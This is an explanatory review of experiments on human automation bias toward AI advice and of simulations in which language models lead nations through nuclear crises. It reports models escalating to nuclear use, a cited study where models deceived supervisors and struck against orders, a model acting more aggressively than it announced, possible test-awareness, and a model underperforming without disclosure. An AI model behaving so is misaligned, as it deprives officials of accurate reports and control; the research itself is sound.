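Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People at the bottom of the index switched about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a modest background and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, complete beginners are wary of the algorithm, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and the best informed are more selective.

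Confidence mattered too. After advice from an AI, people who had got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got none right. People also seemed to hold humans and machines to different standards. When the adviser was well tested, they were most likely to follow a human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they preferred the AI.

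Someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well, so the main measure, whether people change their answers, shows how much they rely on an AI but only indirectly whether they rely on it too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). The task was also hard. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than tossing a coin, and a person who is guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested system.

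### Cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured the two errors separately. In May 2025, they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the results with those of 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For this part of the analysis, they used only rounds with AI advice at the easier level, where participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide, and sorted the responses into four groups:

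| | The AI's advice was wrong | The AI's advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Participant switched to follow it | Automation bias | Correct use |
| Participant did not switch | Correct rejection | Algorithm aversion |

The cadets showed automation bias in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. Rates of algorithm aversion were almost identical, at 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. They estimated that a cadet would follow the bad advice 8.3% of the time and a member of the public 18.2%.

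The cadets were also better *calibrated*, meaning their trust was closer to what the adviser deserved. Across the whole test, they switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training (8.5% against 4.6%), and whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The matched members of the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people. Among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points.

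The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. The 702 members of the public each did five easier rounds, and an AI gave the advice in about 45% of them, or roughly 1,580 rounds. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592 rounds, so they seem to have included those in which the AI agreed with the participant. Someone who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms. If so, the 45% aversion figure greatly overstates how often people rejected good advice, and it is doubtful that aversion is far more common than bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

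The result for automation bias is more reliable. Bad advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right. The cadets probably had more opportunities to be misled, because they were right 77% of the time during practice, compared with 52% for the public. If first answers were as accurate in the test as during practice, and half the advice was wrong, bad advice overturned about one in ten of the cadets' correct answers and one in three of the public's.

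It is less clear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches all of them about AI and about making decisions in combat, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that this training made the difference. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more familiar. They were also volunteers (45% of those invited) from one country's army, while the comparison group came from nine countries. Practice scores did not explain the gap in the statistical analysis, although five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

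### From a survey to a crisis

The cadets spent about 12 minutes on the survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and nobody would die if they were wrong. In a real crisis, an officer might check a recommendation more carefully because so much depended on it, or might be too tired and frightened to check it at all. We can't tell from the experiments which effect would be stronger.

Participants also had to commit to an answer before they heard the advice, which probably made them more willing to defend their own judgement. In much military work the advice comes first, as when a Patriot crew sees the computer's label for a target before forming its own view. The test also could not detect *errors of omission*, in which people fail to act because a system has given no warning, as some staff may have done before the strike on the school in Minab.

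Long experience with a reliable machine might be the biggest difference. The advice in the experiment was wrong half the time, but a warning system that unreliable would never enter service. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a system get everything right for five years may therefore be much easier to mislead than a cadet who started using it ten minutes ago.

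These experiments therefore apply best to junior staff doing a narrow task, such as identifying aircraft. They are good evidence that bad advice misleads some groups more easily than others, and they give some reason to hope that training helps. They provide little evidence about how a president would judge a missile warning in ten minutes. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the test with sergeants and with officers later in their careers, who might be more or less prone to either error.

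They also caution that an operator's bias is only one source of harm. If senior people write standing procedures directing staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault is theirs. They interpret Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza similarly. They think early reports that officers had only seconds to check each name were probably wrong, and that the use of the program reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. A well-calibrated operator can't do much about a threshold someone else set, or about an order to approve more targets than anyone could check.

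### Language models as national leaders

Anyone considering AI advice in a nuclear crisis needs to know what the AI would recommend, as well as how people treat the advice. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first careful tests of what models recommend, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They used five models that are now old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm.

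In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each led a fictional country for 14 days. Every day they could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences. One scenario began peacefully, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack. The researchers ran each model ten times in each scenario, for a total of 150 simulations.

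They scored each action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for carrying on as usual, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. The scores follow the formula 2ˣ − 4, with *x* rising from 1 to 6, so each step up adds twice as much as the one before. A country that took one de-escalatory action and one violent action in a day would score 26.

None of the five models significantly de-escalated over the two weeks in any scenario. GPT-3.5's average daily escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 in the peaceful scenario. Escalation was often sudden, and Rivera and colleagues found no reliable way to predict it. All the models built up their armed forces, even when nobody had attacked them. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, and GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat rarely used them. GPT-4-Base once justified an attack with the words "We have it!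 Let's use it," and about 7% of its actions were nuclear.

The base model's record suggests that safety training made a large difference, but the problem persisted in later models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models. In simulations, some of these models deceived their supervisors or launched nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning ability did not prevent this.

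### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), a professor at King's College London, tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The seven scenarios included a dispute over an alliance, a competition for resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

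On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ranked these on a scale from −95 to 1,000, but the models received only verbal descriptions. The table shows how often each model reached the nuclear steps.

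| Share of its games in which a model reached this step | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of battlefield nuclear weapons (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear attack (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold", Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). They treated total annihilation as the line to avoid, whereas people have generally drawn it at any nuclear use. Rivals reduced their level of force after only 25% of the 268 nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, even when it was losing badly.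 The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position.

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. In the two cases involving GPT-5.2, the model had chosen a lower step, but one close enough to the maximum that a random accident built into the simulation raised it to all-out war. Payne included such accidents to represent technical failures and misunderstandings, and did not tell the rival that the move was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86% of games.

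Deadlines seemed to change behaviour sharply. Nine games had no time limit, and 12 had to end by a set turn. GPT-5.2 was cautious when there was no limit and lost all four of its games against other models. It used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and won six out of eight. The median of its highest step in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. In one game, Gemini mentioned GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini's side.

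This matters for safety testing because a model that seems restrained in one kind of test may be far more aggressive in another. But the evidence that deadlines caused the change is limited. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, a split at least this uneven would have had about a 6% chance of occurring. The deadlines also came with particular stories, including fear of a first strike, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two. With a deadline, a losing side knew exactly when its defeat would become final, but it did not have less time to think, as a president would.

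The models also misled one another. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at higher levels it usually did something more aggressive than it had announced. Its rivals could see this pattern in the record but failed to adapt. Deceiving an opponent is normal in strategy, and the game allowed it, so this doesn't prove that Claude would deceive the official using it. But it shows that a model that is reliable when little is at stake can become unreliable as the stakes rise, so its record in routine work is a weak guide to how it will behave in a crisis.

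### Asking the same question five times

The outcome of a single game may depend as much on chance as on the model. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) therefore asked simpler questions many times in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concerned escalation in a crisis and 25 each concerned arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop another country from building them. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country that had to decide and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

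In the escalation scenarios, the models had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The main score, the share of answers that chose either nuclear option, ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

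The models often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, although the wording was identical apart from the order of the options. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42%. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five in response to a certain question, an official who asks once has an 80% chance of not seeing that recommendation. An official who does see it won't learn from that one answer that the model usually advises something else.

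The models also chose a nuclear option more often when they advised North Korea (31% of answers) than when they advised the United States (about 10%). Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some threaten early use. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect than the country did. They increased nuclear recommendations significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

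How forcefully a model acted in the escalation scenarios did not predict its other answers. Claude was among the least forceful models in those scenarios but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Almost every answer from every model opposed building nuclear weapons.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64% of the games it played in Payne's study, but recommended their use in under 2% of its answers in this benchmark. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts whole games and the second counts single answers. A model with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games. The rest of the gap probably reflects the setting, since a contest with a rival, a reputation to protect and a winner at the end seems to produce much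 more aggression than a single question does.

### How much do simulations prove?

The models may have escalated because they knew they were playing a game, in which firing an imaginary missile isn't wrong. Rivera and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences and by not mentioning a simulation. The models still escalated, but the countries had names such as Red and Purple, so a model could easily have guessed that the crisis was fictional. If a model does behave differently when it believes a crisis is fictional, anyone who wants to use it has a problem, because exercises can't show whether it would be more or less dangerous in a real crisis.

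The prompts clearly drive some of the results. Payne told some models in their scenarios that an opportunity "may not come again", and the models repeated this phrase when explaining why they had to attack. The benchmark allowed only fixed answers, which left out much of what diplomats do. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of answers on escalation and 14 of 24 answers on arms control. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed conditional cooperation.

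Rivera and colleagues reply that real users will also write prompts that include their own goals and background. That is a good answer to the charge that the tests are useless, but it doesn't settle doubts about any particular percentage. No study can establish how often "AI" would recommend nuclear war, because the answer depends on the model, the country, the wording and chance. An official who relied on one of these models would face the same uncertainty, and probably wouldn't ask the question five times to see how the answers vary.

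Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, accept that such games can teach us about language models but not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They argue that the purpose of a wargame is to study human judgement, including the discussion afterwards about why players did what they did. They also find the escalation unsurprising, because models are trained on published texts. The classic books on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, while far less has been published on how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts for private meetings that are not covered in the training texts.

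This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on a different collection of texts. If it is right, the problem may be partly fixable, and a model advising a government might take public threats by that government or its enemy more literally than the people who wrote them did.

A more serious weakness is that the studies lack a human comparison. Payne can contrast his models with the 80 years in which no state has used a nuclear weapon in war, but real leaders have never faced his scenarios, and he concedes that the human record may be partly due to luck. The benchmark also has no expert answers to compare with those of the models. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, though those games had different rules.

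No government has proposed letting a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as Payne acknowledges, and Jensen and colleagues oppose the idea. They worry that models may shape the assessments and options that reach the people who do decide. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American contracts that make such influence more plausible. One of them, Thunderforge, uses language models to draft operational plans and test possible courses of action for US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, with human oversight. Scale AI, a contractor on the project, also employs several of the benchmark's researchers. Thunderforge is not a nuclear system, but carrying out a conventional plan can start a crisis in which leaders consider nuclear weapons. In Drinkall's 90 simulations of non-nuclear crises, all three models tested chose some civilian targets.

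The experiments on people and those on models have so far been mostly separate. Schwartz and Horowitz asked how people would react to an enemy's automated threat, not to advice from their own side's AI. The cadets judged pictures of aircraft, where they could check the answer, while the models gave opinions on questions that have no agreed answer. An official who received a model's list of options in a crisis would face the difficulties of both. Jensen and colleagues name this kind of interaction as a subject for future research.

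Such an official would also have to trust the model's account of its own work. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without disclosing it. If a model preparing a military assessment did the same, the official could have the time and authority to reject its advice but see no reason to.
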